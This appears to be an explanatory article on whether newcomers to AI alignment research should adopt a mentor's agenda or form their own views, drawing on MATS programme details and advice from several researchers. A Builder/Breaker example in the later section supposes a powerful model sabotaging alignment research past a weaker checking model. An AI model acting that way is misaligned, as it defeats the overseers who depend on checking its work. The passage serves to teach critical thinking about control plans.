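# Whether junior alignment researchers should adopt a mentor's agenda or pursue their own

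## How mentorship programmes settle what a newcomer works on

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to limit the harm when they don't. Newcomers often enter the field through mentorship programmes, which pair a newcomer (the fellow) with an established researcher (the mentor) for about three months. One such programme, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), reports that 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021 and that three quarters of its alumni now work in the field.

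A fellow has about twelve weeks and a mentor who usually has a full-time job elsewhere. Many fellows also arrive with a research idea of their own. They can work on the mentor's questions, their own idea, or something in between, but they have to decide near the start, often before they know the field well enough to judge either.

A *research agenda* is a connected set of questions and methods that a researcher or lab pursues over years, with a reason why answering them would help. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has one in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. According to MATS, he works out what stands in the way of being in a good position by the time of AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability), then picks the parts of that problem that researchers can study on today's models. Agendas can also change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post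 by Smith, Nanda and six others, describes how their team turned within a year from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to this more practical agenda.

Thomas Larsen, now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, joined MATS in 2022. In a testimonial for the programme, he recalls that he would otherwise have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, because he liked the mathematics and had no inside view on which parts of alignment mattered. An *inside view* is one that a person bases on their own understanding of the arguments and could reconstruct without appealing to authority.

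*Deference* means acting on someone else's judgement because they seem more likely to be right, without having checked their reasons. For example, a fellow is deferring if they build tests for deceptive models because their mentor ranks deception as the main danger, but could not defend that ranking to a sceptic.

*Research taste* is the ability to judge, before doing the work, which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. For example, it takes taste to foresee that an elaborate new lie detector for models will find nothing beyond what reading the model's written reasoning would reveal. Mentors don't all use the term the same way. In one MATS stream description, it means putting impact ahead of interest and designing each project around a specific plan for impact.

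### How MATS works

Applicants make their first choice of agenda before any project exists. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the page for the cohort that finished on 4 December, they first apply to one or more of seven tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance. Those who advance then apply to streams within those tracks. Each stream is a group of fellows who work under one mentor or team of mentors, and has its own agenda. Applicants can apply to any number of streams, and MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. Some streams may also require interviews, coding assessments, work tests or writing samples.

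So much of what a newcomer works on is settled before the first day. Someone who applies to eight streams in the hope of getting into one has already accepted eight agendas as good enough. The remaining question on arrival is how much room the stream leaves for their own ideas.

MATS planned 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026, its largest cohort to that date. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors for the year before. As part of a move to three fellowships a year, MATS ran its first autumn cohort in 2026, for ten weeks. The next cohort returns to twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027. MATS offers its fellows $6,400 a month, plus a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. Applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December.

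Time with the mentor is scarce. Over twelve weeks, MATS asks fellows for 40 hours of research a week and tells them to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, with messages in between. Many streams offer more. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical group in Berkeley, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical foundations of agency and trust, adds a two-hour group meeting to the weekly hour. A biosecurity mentor in the autumn cohort offered half an hour every Monday and Thursday and told fellows not to expect help debugging code.

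Research managers, MATS staff who meet most fellows and mentors weekly, fill part of the gap by helping to plan the work and stepping in when a project stalls. In an older post, MATS gave another reason for offering one-to-one support separate from the mentor's, which is that fellows can raise problems they would not take to the person evaluating them. Doubts about the mentor's agenda could well be among those problems.

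Fellows have two milestones: a written Research Plan around the middle of the programme and a presentation at a closing symposium. In 2024, MATS asked for the plan about a month in. It was to include a threat model (a specific account of how an AI system could cause serious harm), a theory of change (the steps by which the research is supposed to reduce that harm), and the project's deliverables.

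For most fellows, though, the twelve-week main programme is the shorter part of their time at MATS. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, up from about four months in 2024, and more than 80% of those who apply now get it. In January 2026, MATS reported that about 75% of all fellows continue, and estimated that the extension makes up about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. MATS expects fellows to work with high autonomy during the extension. A fellow with their own idea could therefore work on the mentor's question during the main programme and save the idea for the extension. Admission to the extension depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones, so a fellow who departs from the mentor's question early takes some risk of losing the extension, when pursuing their own idea would be easiest.

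### From an assigned project to free choice

MATS says that, in general, fellows and mentors develop research directions together, "with increasing independence throughout the program", but the descriptions of individual streams vary considerably.

In some streams, the mentors choose the project's direction. Asymmetric Security, a company that applies AI to cyberdefence, runs a stream on realistic benchmarks for defensive security work. Its mentors write in MATS's *Asymmetric Security* that they will assign the project direction and that fellows will have "significant tactical freedom". In an autumn 2026 stream on scheming, meaning AI systems that pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, the two mentors also set the high-level direction, though they said they did not yet know exactly what the project would look like.

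Other mentors offer fellows a choice of projects. One who works on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, proposes several projects by default and lets fellows pitch their own. A theory mentor in London discusses a few projects with each fellow and gives them time to work on each before they choose. The largest selection comes from a coalition of mentors that MATS called the "megastream" in summer 2026 and the Anthropic stream in the autumn. It opens with a pitch session. In the summer version, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations describe projects they want done. Fellows may pitch too. They get about a week to try things out, then submit their preferences. From week two, each has a project whose pitcher serves as primary mentor and main decision-maker on key milestones.

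A fellow who chooses from a mentor's list of projects may still run the chosen project largely alone. One mentor in a Google DeepMind stream on scheming and control proposes projects they consider important and tractable, then expects fellows to "fully own" them and consult as needed. Arthur Conmy, who tests interpretability techniques on safety problems, prefers more involvement. He values a good sense of the right next step, but finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to execute fast. A fellow who already works quickly would do well with him, but might get less practice at steering a project.

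Some mentors and fellows choose a project through discussion. Demski talks through the current state of his research and the fellow's interests, aiming to settle on a topic by week two. At ARC, the mentor and fellow decide together, based on ARC's research goals and the fellow's preferences. The biosecurity mentor with the Monday and Thursday meetings gives fellows "wide latitude" to choose, including ideas the mentor has not thought of, but keeps a veto to make sure the project is useful and viable. One stream in MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* also requires sign-off, and its mentors may ask a fellow who moves outside the target area to change scope.

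Some newcomers can choose their own projects, though this is more common at the edges of technical alignment research than at its centre. Another strategy stream allows fellows to pursue their own research within three broad themes, one of them nuclear and AI-enabled strategic threats. In MATS's *Systems Security*, a group of mentors promises "full freedom" to fellows who want to build products or organisations, and asks only for rough ideas at the start. Lisa Thiergart, a former MATS fellow, co-mentors a security stream in which fellows have to propose and iterate on ideas independently. Its entry, MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, therefore discourages people who need heavily structured guidance. Outside MATS, the governance institute GovAI runs seasonal fellowships in which participants carry out a research project "of their choice" with a supervisor's guidance,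 according to GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026).

Calling a project "assigned" or "freely chosen" can mislead. Researchers on an assigned project may still make most of their weekly decisions themselves, such as which experiment to run, which baseline to compare against and when to give up. Those who choose their own project nearly always do so within a theme that someone else drew up.

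### Time to explore

How long a stream lets fellows explore before choosing a project probably matters as much as who proposes the project. Team Shard, a stream mentored by Alex Turner, an independent researcher, and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, spent about five of its twelve weeks exploring, according to a fellow who worked with them from January to March 2026. The team ran small experiments to see whether ideas were promising and looked for a project that excited them. The mentors explicitly encouraged fellows to pursue their own ideas. As far as the fellow could tell, most other teams spent zero to two weeks looking at one or two projects before starting work.

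That is one person's impression of one cohort, but the stream descriptions fit it. The Anthropic stream allows about a week, and Demski aims for a topic by week two.

Team Shard can spare the time partly because its mentors put in more of their own. Turner and Cloud wrote in *Team Shard* that each of them meets every fellow for about 45 minutes a week, on top of a weekly team lunch. Their stream's agenda includes finding new ways to steer and train models and making Turner's "shard theory" of how values form more mathematically rigorous. But MATS's *Team Shard* also lists "something else" as an option, open to any conceptually motivated experimental work that promotes safe AI. One alumnus credits the stream with teaching them to form their own opinions about alignment and then test those opinions. Turner and Cloud chose that testimonial for a recruiting post, so it is better evidence of what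 they hope to teach than of how often they succeed.

Nanda's stream instead puts exploration before the main programme. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS (2025) announced a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, about eight of whom would go on to twelve weeks in person, for seventeen weeks in all. The other 24 or so would leave after the online phase. Everyone explores while competing for a place, which may not encourage them to try ideas that are unlikely to work. Critics who say that short programmes leave no time to question assumptions are describing the usual programme, which allows a week or two for exploration.

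### Which agendas newcomers meet

If most fellows choose from a list, or from a conversation that starts with one, the contents of the lists shape what the next group of researchers will know how to do. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2 December 2026) examines the projects and mentor streams published by four programmes: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg wrote it after months of applying for short posts in AI safety, mostly without success. To see where the field is betting on training its next researchers, Garg labelled each project and stream with its research themes, such as mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model). Garg argues that a fellowship project is "more like a bet than a menu", since it reflects a senior researcher's agenda, and an applicant can sometimes guess the theory of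 change behind it.

According to MATS's own lists, the Anthropic stream alone covers AI control, scalable oversight (supervising models whose work people cannot easily check), model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it), model internals, model welfare and security. The empirical track adds evaluations, red-teaming and robustness. Demski and ARC work on more mathematical topics, and MATS has recently added tracks for biosecurity and for founding new organisations.

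A survey of this kind measures the supply of projects. If a theme has many listed projects, many mentors want help with it, perhaps because it is important or because it divides into pieces that a newcomer can finish in three months. The list does not show what fellows end up doing, because many streams let them pitch or reshape a project. It does show applicants how much the available projects limit their choice before they have any say.

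### Whose project, and whose beliefs

Advice on whether to follow a mentor often conflates the choice of whose project to work on with the choice of whose beliefs to hold about what is dangerous and what would help. A fellow can follow the mentor on one and not the other. For example, someone assigned to a cybersecurity benchmark may think the mentor's threat model is wrong and still want the engineering practice. MATS's advice to "download but don't defer" depends on fellows being able to learn a mentor's views in detail without adopting them.

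Fellows can develop their own views while working under a mentor. Larsen's self-study of infra-Bayesianism would have been independent of any mentor, but by his own account he had no worked-out reason to think it important. He says that MATS, where he worked under two established researchers, gave him a deeper view of the problem. Jesse Hoogland, who now directs the research organisation Timaeus, became interested in how models develop during training while he was a fellow in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI. That interest led to a new agenda, developmental interpretability. MATS features both men on its front page because things went well for them, so their cases are little evidence of how often a mentor's stream leaves room for a fellow's own views.

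In the Research Plan that MATS described in 2024, a fellow commits to both a project and a set of beliefs within a few pages. The deliverables define the project, while the threat model and theory of change state the beliefs. A fellow can fill in those last two parts by working through the argument or by copying the mentor's.

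## The case for starting on a mentor's agenda

Researchers who tell newcomers to start on a mentor's agenda mostly argue that it is a good way to learn, even if the mentor is wrong about which problems matter most. A newcomer's first ideas are usually bad, because they don't know the past work and have run few experiments. Discovering that an idea is bad can take months. A mentor's idea is more likely to be good, and the mentor will notice when the work goes wrong. Working on it teaches the newcomer research taste, and after a few years they can set their own direction.

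### Testing ideas on senior researchers

In a 2021 post, Toby Shevlane advised people in their first couple of years of research to think like startup founders, who expect most of their product ideas to be bad and test them on customers with little effort. A researcher's customers are the other researchers who might read the work. Shevlane was finishing a PhD in AI governance at the time and had spent about two and a half years at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute in Oxford. BlueDot's *Rapidly testing your project*, a unit of an online AI safety course, lists the post as a resource.

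Shevlane estimates, without giving data, that 80% to 100% of a new researcher's project ideas are bad. By a project idea he means a topic with a framing of the problem and some promising arguments or results to aim for. If he is right, and a fellow's favourite idea is no better than the rest, a fellow who spends all twelve weeks on it has at most a one in five chance of having chosen a worthwhile project. The fellow would also struggle to judge the idea, since in Shevlane's experience a favourite idea feels great at the time but looks baffling years later.

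He writes that, ideally, someone senior tells you what to work on. This rarely happens, because it takes up their time and they don't want to give their best ideas to someone who might execute them badly. Instead, he suggests writing out at least ten ideas and asking a senior person to rank the best few, because people tend to respond to a single idea with polite interest, which is weak feedback. If one of the ten clearly excites someone, he would rebuild the project around the exact question that excited them. He also thinks that if a respected researcher is willing to supervise a project, that is a very strong reason to do it. Mentorship programmes make this easier than it was for him, since a mentor who lists a project for fellows has already judged it worthwhile and offered to supervise it.

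Shevlane's own early successes fit the advice loosely. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, many AI researchers on Twitter reacted badly, and Shevlane dropped his plans for the day to catalogue their tweets. Colleagues were more excited than he expected, and the work grew into a case study for his PhD. His most successful paper began in a GovAI meeting, as a casual remark about whether publishing an AI model helps people defend against its misuse. Allan Dafoe, who led GovAI, was enthusiastic, and they wrote the paper together. Nobody senior assigned either project; Shevlane found the material and used senior people's reactions to decide what to pursue. His experience is therefore better evidence for letting senior researchers choose among a newcomer's ideas than for having the newcomer work on theirs.

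Shevlane also gives a counterexample. Colleagues were lukewarm when he first described a paper on structured access, a way for developers to let people use an AI system under controlled conditions. He wrote it anyway, and they became excited once they saw a draft. He takes this to mean that, with more experience, he could trust his own ideas slightly more. But senior people had misjudged the idea from a short description, which is also all they get when they rank a list of ten ideas.

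### Deferring to an adviser while junior

Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021) similarly advises alignment researchers to generally defer to their adviser on the choice of project while they are junior, and to act with more conviction as time passes. Shah did his PhD at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and went on to work on DeepMind's safety team. He had very rarely seen cases where a first-year student's research intuitions were better than a professor's, but had seen this more often with students in their fourth year or later. In the comments under Shevlane's post, he recommended deferring to experts for about three years and then trusting your own intuitions.

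Shah also explained there that early ideas tend to be flawed because a junior researcher may not know the existing work, may have misunderstood the goal of the field, or may lack the intuitions that come from hands-on experience. He thinks it is very hard to make up for this with armchair reasoning, however good. Nanda describes one version of the problem in his 2025 guide to interpretability research, where he says newcomers often work on things the field has moved on from because they are still catching up on the literature and don't realise that interest has faded.

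Mentors can get caught up in the same fads, though. One of Nanda's examples is the run of papers making small improvements to sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. He was involved in some of those papers. A fellow who trusted Nanda's judgement at the time could have taken on a project that he now calls part of a fad.

Shah's FAQ also gives an example where the newcomer should not follow the expert. Bob wants to enter the field and asks Alice, an expert he trusts, what is most valuable to work on. She replies that it is probably the robustness of neural networks, meaning how reliably they behave on unusual or hostile inputs. Her answer is a brief summary of a detailed picture of AI risk. If Bob starts a project from that summary alone, he will probably improve some kind of robustness that Alice didn't have in mind and that does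 nothing for alignment. Shah puts Bob's chance of valuable progress at perhaps 1%.

Now suppose Bob thinks the problem through and comes to favour impact regularisation, which discourages AI systems from causing large side effects. He understands why this would help, so his chance of valuable progress might be 50%. Robustness would have to be more than fifty times as valuable to be the better choice, and Shah doubts that it is, even though he would bet that Alice is right rather than Bob.

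One commenter asked how this example fitted with telling junior people to defer. Shah answered that Alice had given Bob about five minutes, while the senior people in Shevlane's account had given at least several hours of feedback between them. He would not advise anyone to work on a senior person's idea without that person's continuing feedback. In a comment on a later post by Nanda, Shah added that Bob could work on Alice's agenda if she is around to mentor him, an option the FAQ had left out. Shah thought this would probably do more direct good than either of Bob's other choices.

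Most fellowships should meet this condition. MATS tells fellows to expect an hour a week with their mentor, which adds up to twelve hours over the main programme. The condition rules out picking a problem from a senior researcher's published list and working on it alone, or staying on an assigned project after the mentor has stopped turning up, because in both cases the newcomer, like Bob, has only a phrase to work from.

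### Learning taste on a borrowed project

*How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), which draws on his experience of supervising more than 20 papers, divides research into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up the results. Choosing can be quick if a mentor supplies the problem, and Nanda recommends leaning on a mentor for the first project or two. The later stages also take taste, which a fellow on an assigned project can practise by telling interesting anomalies from boring ones, designing experiments that separate rival explanations, and deciding which findings to leave out.

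In his guide to interpretability research, last updated in September 2025, Nanda recommends leaving idea generation until later because skills with slow feedback take longer to learn. A researcher finds out within minutes or hours whether an experiment's code works, but learning when to abandon a direction takes weeks, and learning to generate good ideas takes months. He suggests starting with the fast skills and "cheating" on the slow ones, for example by extending a published paper or getting an idea from a mentor. A twelve-week programme has room for hundreds of small experiments but only a few project ideas, so a fellow will learn much more about running experiments than about choosing projects, even if they choose their own. Ethan Perez of Anthropic also treats execution as the bottleneck.

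Nanda warns that novices often become convinced of a research direction well before they learn to doubt bad ones. He thinks they can learn from pursuing such a conviction once or twice and being wrong, especially in a throwaway project of a few days.

Fellows can practise judging ideas while they work on someone else's. Nanda suggests they list their own ideas, privately rate each out of ten, compare their ratings with the mentor's, and ask about the biggest gaps. Before each meeting, they can also write down what they expect the mentor to say. This gives them feedback every week, whereas a full project would take months to provide it. But they learn to predict the mentor, and Nanda says many mentors are not great researchers and may have bad taste.

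In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo (2023) argues that alignment is short of mentors, so people with little research experience should make it their main priority to find the best mentor they can. Because most of the best mentors were not yet working on alignment, he suggests looking outside the field too, as long as the mentor would be excited to supervise something relevant to it. A newcomer who follows this advice chooses the mentor first and largely accepts the mentor's agenda. The shortage may have eased for those who get into a programme. MATS now has enough mentors that an applicant has a fair chance of finding one whose agenda they already like.

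Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, also wants junior researchers to get hands-on. He saw many who hoped to do "conceptual research", by which he means high-level thinking about possible solutions. He tells them to assume that such work is useless until it leads to code or theorems, and that they will have to produce those themselves. His main exception is threat modelling, though he finds most of it too vague to be useful. He thinks a senior researcher with intuitions from hands-on work may be able to step back and think at a high level, but he expects planning to do this to lead junior researchers away from useful work. He accepts that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, and advises anyone attempting it to choose research with fast feedback.

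### The cost of looking for the right agenda first

In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, written in 2022 after about two years of getting into the field, Nanda describes trying to work out his own view before committing to anything. People had told him to form an inside view instead of working on things because smarter people cared about them. He took this to mean that he had to establish, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research directions were useful. Many smart researchers contradicted each other on these questions, so he was trying to answer questions that most of them must have got wrong. The anxiety almost made him give up on the field.

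Instead, he took a year out and did three internships, at FHI, DeepMind and CHAI, on mathematical theory, fairness and interpretability. He then joined Anthropic to work on interpretability with Chris Olah, though he wasn't sure this was the best option. His views became clearer as he did research and talked to Olah and others, but he still deferred to others on a lot. A researcher at OpenAI had told him their own views had formed in much the same way.

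This is one person's story, and Nanda describes himself as generally anxious. When Shah later asked what fraction of people who try to build inside views have such problems, Nanda guessed maybe 40%. He added that the people he hears from are a heavily skewed sample.

In a follow-up post, Nanda argues that people overrate inside views as a way of finding the truth. A view you build yourself feels true, but many people have built their own, and these views contradict one another. As crude alternatives, he suggests taking a majority vote of five alignment researchers you respect, or picking one of the five at random and believing everything they believe. He thinks neither method is great, but predicts that they would still get closer to the truth than the vast majority of inside views.

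Shah objected that researchers need an inside view for a different reason, to make their research better. It guides their small everyday decisions, and someone trying to discover something new can't defer to an expert on all of them. Nanda agreed that he had undersold this, and said he had been writing partly for people in policy, operations and community building. He still thought researchers could form their views while working under a mentor.

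In his first post, Nanda also argues for committing to one person's agenda even if you can't tell whose is right. If ten good safety researchers all believe different things, you might give each a 10% chance of being correct. You could divide your time among their agendas, or pick one researcher at random, adopt their views completely and work on their agenda. Nanda expects picking one to achieve more. On average, a tenth of your time goes to the correct agenda either way, so picking one is better if depth matters enough that a year on one agenda produces more than ten times as much as five weeks.

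That is a good reason to commit to an agenda, but it would apply equally to your own if it were as likely to be right as the others. The advantage of the mentor's agenda is the mentor's guidance. Nanda thinks a mentor's job is to lend you their conceptual frameworks, which you slowly absorb and then add to. He credits his access to Olah with making him far more effective.

Shah formed his own views largely by shutting himself in his room for months to think about safety, along with reading and talking to other students. He says the research he did at the time was mostly irrelevant. He thinks working on a topic gives you an inside view of that topic but does less for your view of AI risk as a whole, because you can't run experiments on AGI. He still considers it reasonable to defer to others when choosing an area and build your own view only within it. But a fellow who also wants an overall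 view should probably set time aside for it. Nanda suggests spending about 10% of your time on high-level thinking in the long run, and more when major career decisions are close.

### Kulveit's objections

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, commented on Shevlane's post that it needed several caveats. He doesn't believe in a general formula for early success, because young researchers differ so much. He thinks some have great ideas and should work on those, and generally shouldn't adjust to the taste of most senior researchers.

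Shah disagreed. He guessed that over 95% of incoming AI PhD students at Berkeley, which is very selective, have bad ideas in Shevlane's sense. When a commenter asked about the students who turn out best, he guessed with less confidence that more than half of them, and probably more than 80%, also start with bad ideas. Kulveit guessed that about 20% of students at ESPR, a selective summer programme, generally have good ideas while still at high school or in their first year of university. He would often rather they thought about how their teachers might be confused than learned that their ideas are bad.

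Neither Shevlane nor Kulveit had counted anything. They were talking about different groups and may have meant different things by a good idea. Even on Kulveit's figure, four in five of these students don't generally have good ideas, which is close to Shevlane's starting position. The harder problem for a newcomer is telling whether they are an exception, and neither offered a test. Kulveit also worried that years of deferring can replace good taste with someone else's. Shah accepted the risk but would still bet against any particular junior researcher's intuition.

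They also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Shah predicted that more than 80% of people who finish the Berkeley PhD would call their initial ideas significantly worse than their later ones. Kulveit replied that this would not show that they should have deferred more, because anyone who improves will look back on worse ideas, including a student who improved by pursuing bad ideas and watching them fail. He would ask graduates whether they wished they had spent more time on senior people's problems and less on their own.

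Shah agreed that this was closer to the right question but expected the answers to be hard to interpret. He said many students are too deferential throughout the PhD and could rightly wish they had explored more, even if deferring at the start was sensible. But he predicted that few would say their first-year ideas were good and that they would have had more impact by ignoring their adviser.

Kulveit also cautioned that the advice suits some fields better than others. AI governance, as Dafoe studies it, divides fairly neatly into sub-problems that senior people can hand to junior ones. A pre-paradigmatic field, whose researchers don't yet agree on the main questions or on what counts as progress, is harder to divide this way. Shevlane accepted that his advice might not carry over and added a line saying so. Shah was less sure about this caveat than about the others, but thought the advice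 applied at least to technical AI safety.

Ngo advises newcomers to technical alignment to find a mentor, but he advises newcomers to governance research to pick one topic and try to become an expert on it. He lists about two dozen topics on which he wished there were a world expert, such as how to detect data centres, and thinks someone with no background could plausibly advance one of them within six months. A newcomer can hardly defer to an expert on a topic that has none, although choosing from Ngo's list would still mean relying on his judgment about which topics matter.

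Kulveit also thinks that Shevlane's approach is mostly a way to win the attention of senior researchers, and that the best early work in AI safety seems to come from people who follow their curiosity, reason from first principles and ignore authority. He cited a set of posts by John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, and the 2019 mesa-optimizers paper, which set out how training could produce a model that pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it on.

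Shah thought the paper fitted Shevlane's advice well because, as he understood it, the junior authors had talked a lot with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and elsewhere while writing it. He didn't know Wentworth's history and suspected Wentworth might not have counted as junior. If Wentworth was junior, Shah said, he was a good counterexample.

Both could be right about the paper. It may have started from a self-chosen question and still had the continuing feedback that Shah asks for. In that case, it is an argument against waiting for an assigned project, but not against working closely with senior people. The weight of Wentworth's example also depends on what one thinks of the work. Ngo lists Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts, among the directions that many newcomers overrate.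 Someone who shares that opinion has less reason to treat Wentworth's route as a model for others.

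## The case for forming one's own view from the start

Researchers who want newcomers to form their own view early are less worried about bad first projects than about the beliefs that come with a borrowed one. Their argument has four steps:

1. Alignment is still a pre-paradigmatic field, whose researchers disagree on basic questions.
2. Each agenda therefore rests on background assumptions that other competent researchers reject.
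3. A newcomer who adopts an agenda tends to adopt its assumptions too, without examining them.
4. After a few years, the newcomer's skills, reputation and colleagues all depend on those assumptions, which makes them costly to question.

*The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, a post about choosing a research direction, describes how research can fail by being either too concrete for its findings to carry over to AGI in time or too abstract to connect with real systems in time. Researchers draw these lines in different places depending on how they expect AI to become dangerous, so work that one person finds too abstract may be too concrete for another.

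Researchers also disagree about which part of the problem is hard. Wentworth has complained that alignment researchers most often fail by looking for clever ways to avoid doing hard things. A commenter under *Principles for alignment agency projects* quoted this and gave their own example of a hard thing, helping people all over the world write better reward functions, which are the formulas that define success for an AI system in training.

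The fourth step is easier to dispute. One researcher's parting advice to fellows on another alignment programme was not to trust mentors, employers or funders to check that their work leads towards a solution, and to switch topic if they found that part of the reasoning behind their work was weaker than they had thought. The researcher thought switching was feasible because it is relatively easy to reach the frontier of a subfield in alignment. If that is right, a fellow who spends a year on the wrong agenda loses little ground in skills, and the greater danger is that they stop looking for reasons to leave it.

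### TsviBT on deference

A researcher who has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and posts as TsviBT makes the case at length in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He had spent about a decade on those problems and had mentored a number of people, with unknown success. He wrote the advice in a day, gives no evidence or justification for it, and warns that it is not the consensus.

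His premise is that designing an AGI that does what humans would want is probably harder than anything humanity has ever done, and that nobody is close to knowing how to do it. In the comments, he added that it barely makes sense to call today's leading work "alignment research", and compared the task to reaching the moon from ancient Greece. In this analogy, most current work is like drawing nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to useful lenses. Mathematical work on the foundations of agency is like the early mathematics that led to calculus, which a moon mission would need, but only after a very long time.

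He thinks some current research is useful because it makes the risks of AI easier for other people to see. The best work of this kind, in his view, may be more valuable than alignment research proper, because it helps slow AI development. But a fellow who accepts his premise has little reason to join an agenda just because it produces steady results.

TsviBT tells newcomers to assume that they already defer to others on many important questions. He considers this normal and necessary, but expects it to keep them from contributing much to the hardest problems. He advises them to find out where they are deferring, then gradually stop by investigating those questions themselves. He is most concerned about background questions, because the answers determine what a person studies. For example, a fellow on an AI control project might be able to defend every detail of an experiment without having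 asked whether developers could control a system much more capable than they are.

He still wants newcomers to study what the field has learned about the important questions, while continuing to doubt the background conclusions of the people who teach them. One reason he gives for the field's slow progress is that researchers don't build on those lessons. He also warns against shallow contrarianism. "Alignment to what?" is a good question with no satisfactory answer, but people often ask it because it questions the assumption that is easiest to challenge, and they use it to avoid hearing what an experienced researcher is trying to tell them.

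TsviBT recommends the less mathematical writing on AGI alignment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest researchers. He suggests not reading much more, because he thinks the field has failed even to state its problems well. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to study what others have learned. Newcomers who follow it are also open to Shah's objection that they don't know the existing work. TsviBT relies less on reading than on practice at finding the flaws in ideas, including one's own.

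### Proposing and breaking whole plans

The main exercise TsviBT recommends is Builder/Breaker. A builder proposes a way to make a safe and useful AGI, and a breaker looks for a reason it can't work. One person can play both roles. TsviBT wants people to keep going until they understand the fundamental reason a proposal fails. He suggests breaking five proposals, doing something else for a while, then inventing one or two new ones and breaking those along with some from the literature. He thinks people should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, and ranks it among his most important pieces of advice.

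He tells beginners to practise mainly on full plans, because people who work only on components won't learn about "shell games", in which the difficulty in an alignment plan moves from one component to another so that each looks manageable by itself. The name comes from the trick in which a swindler moves a ball between cups.

Suppose a fellow proposes that a powerful model should do alignment research while a weaker, trusted model checks its work. The breaker objects that the weaker model won't recognise sabotage in research it couldn't have done itself. The builder adds interpretability tools that reveal the powerful model's intentions. The breaker asks who will make sure the tools work on such a powerful model, and the builder replies that the powerful model will do that research too. The plan now relies on the model it was supposed to check. A fellow assigned to improve the weaker model's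 accuracy could do three months of good work without running into this problem.

When a plan fails, TsviBT suggests drawing a much broader conclusion, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and trying to refute that too. He expects many of these conclusions to be wrong, but wants people to have hypotheses they can test. For example, someone who decides that studying neurons is too indirect a way to learn what happens in human minds should ask whether the same objection applies to interpretability research on neural networks. A fellow in an interpretability stream who did this would be questioning the basis of their mentor's agenda.

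### The price of working on neglected questions

TsviBT warns that the most important problems tend to be illegible, meaning that other people can't easily see what the problem is or whether anyone is making progress on it. People who work on them can expect less funding and mentorship, and fewer jobs and collaborators. He suggests also doing some more legible work and keeping the option to leave. He would rather people openly decide that the sacrifice is too great than take a loosely related job and convince themselves that it addresses the hard parts.

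One commenter found all this exciting, but pointed out that talent for such work is also hard to recognize, perhaps even for the person who has it. Newcomers might have to prove themselves in more ordinary technical research first, which could put off experienced people from other disciplines. TsviBT agreed that this was a big problem and said he didn't know what to do about it. He also cautioned that enthusiastic newcomers probably don't yet understand what makes the problem hard, so they can't judge whether they could contribute or would want to.

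He has suggested to about ten people that they take a job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, and more if they make progress. He doesn't know whether this has worked for anyone, except perhaps for himself and a few others who ended up at MIRI. In at least some of those cases, the job had nothing to do with AI safety. He speculates that people who try this tend to adopt their employer's opinions and lose the motivation or spare capacity for their own inquiry. He estimates that he can manage about 0.7 of a serious inquiry at a time, so a demanding project with a mentor would leave someone like him no room for a second question. He thinks the obvious way to test people is to pay them for one to four years of independent investigation, though this would be expensive for everyone involved.

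He recommends that mentors who want to train people for this work give very motivated fellows firm but abstract advice, as a climbing coach might tell a climber to try a wider range of methods instead of saying where to put their foot. He also advises mentors not to tell fellows to defer to a particular person on a key question, because this teaches them that it is all right to defer on such questions. A mentor could follow this advice and still give the continuing feedback that Shah asks for, but more of it would be about how the fellow is thinking than about which experiment to run next.

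### How an apprenticeship can replace a good question

In the 2021 thread about Shevlane's post, Kulveit worried that the three years of deference Shah recommended would change what people want to study. Most people can retrain their intuitions a great deal in that time, which is partly why deference is recommended. He thought this was especially dangerous when the question a newcomer cares about has no experts but a similar question does. The newcomer may then switch to the similar question because it already has PhD programmes, senior researchers and established directions. If the original question was better, they may lose the taste they would need to recognise that.

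Kulveit's example is quantum physics. He guesses that researchers could have discovered much of the basis of quantum information theory, the theory behind quantum computers, far earlier. For decades, many young physicists were curious about what quantum mechanics implies about reality and dissatisfied with the standard answer, the Copenhagen interpretation. In his account, their elders told them that this was a bad topic for a PhD and that real progress came from calculation. They learned to admire difficult integrals and to look down on deep questions that needed only high-school algebra. Kulveit suspects that by the fourth year of their PhDs, many of them would have called this change an improvement. If he is right, researchers who look back on their early ideas as foolish may have adopted their supervisors' taste without improving their own.

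Shah agreed that it would be bad to replace the question, and that people shouldn't defer where there are no relevant experts. Even then, he would consider working in an unrelated area for a couple of years before coming back. He couldn't imagine losing a driving question this way himself, but he accepted that others do. Sometimes, he thought, they realise the question was confused, but often they absorb the culture around them and forget what they had cared about. He mostly didn't discuss the physics, because it sounded like a just-so story and he didn't know the area well enough to judge.

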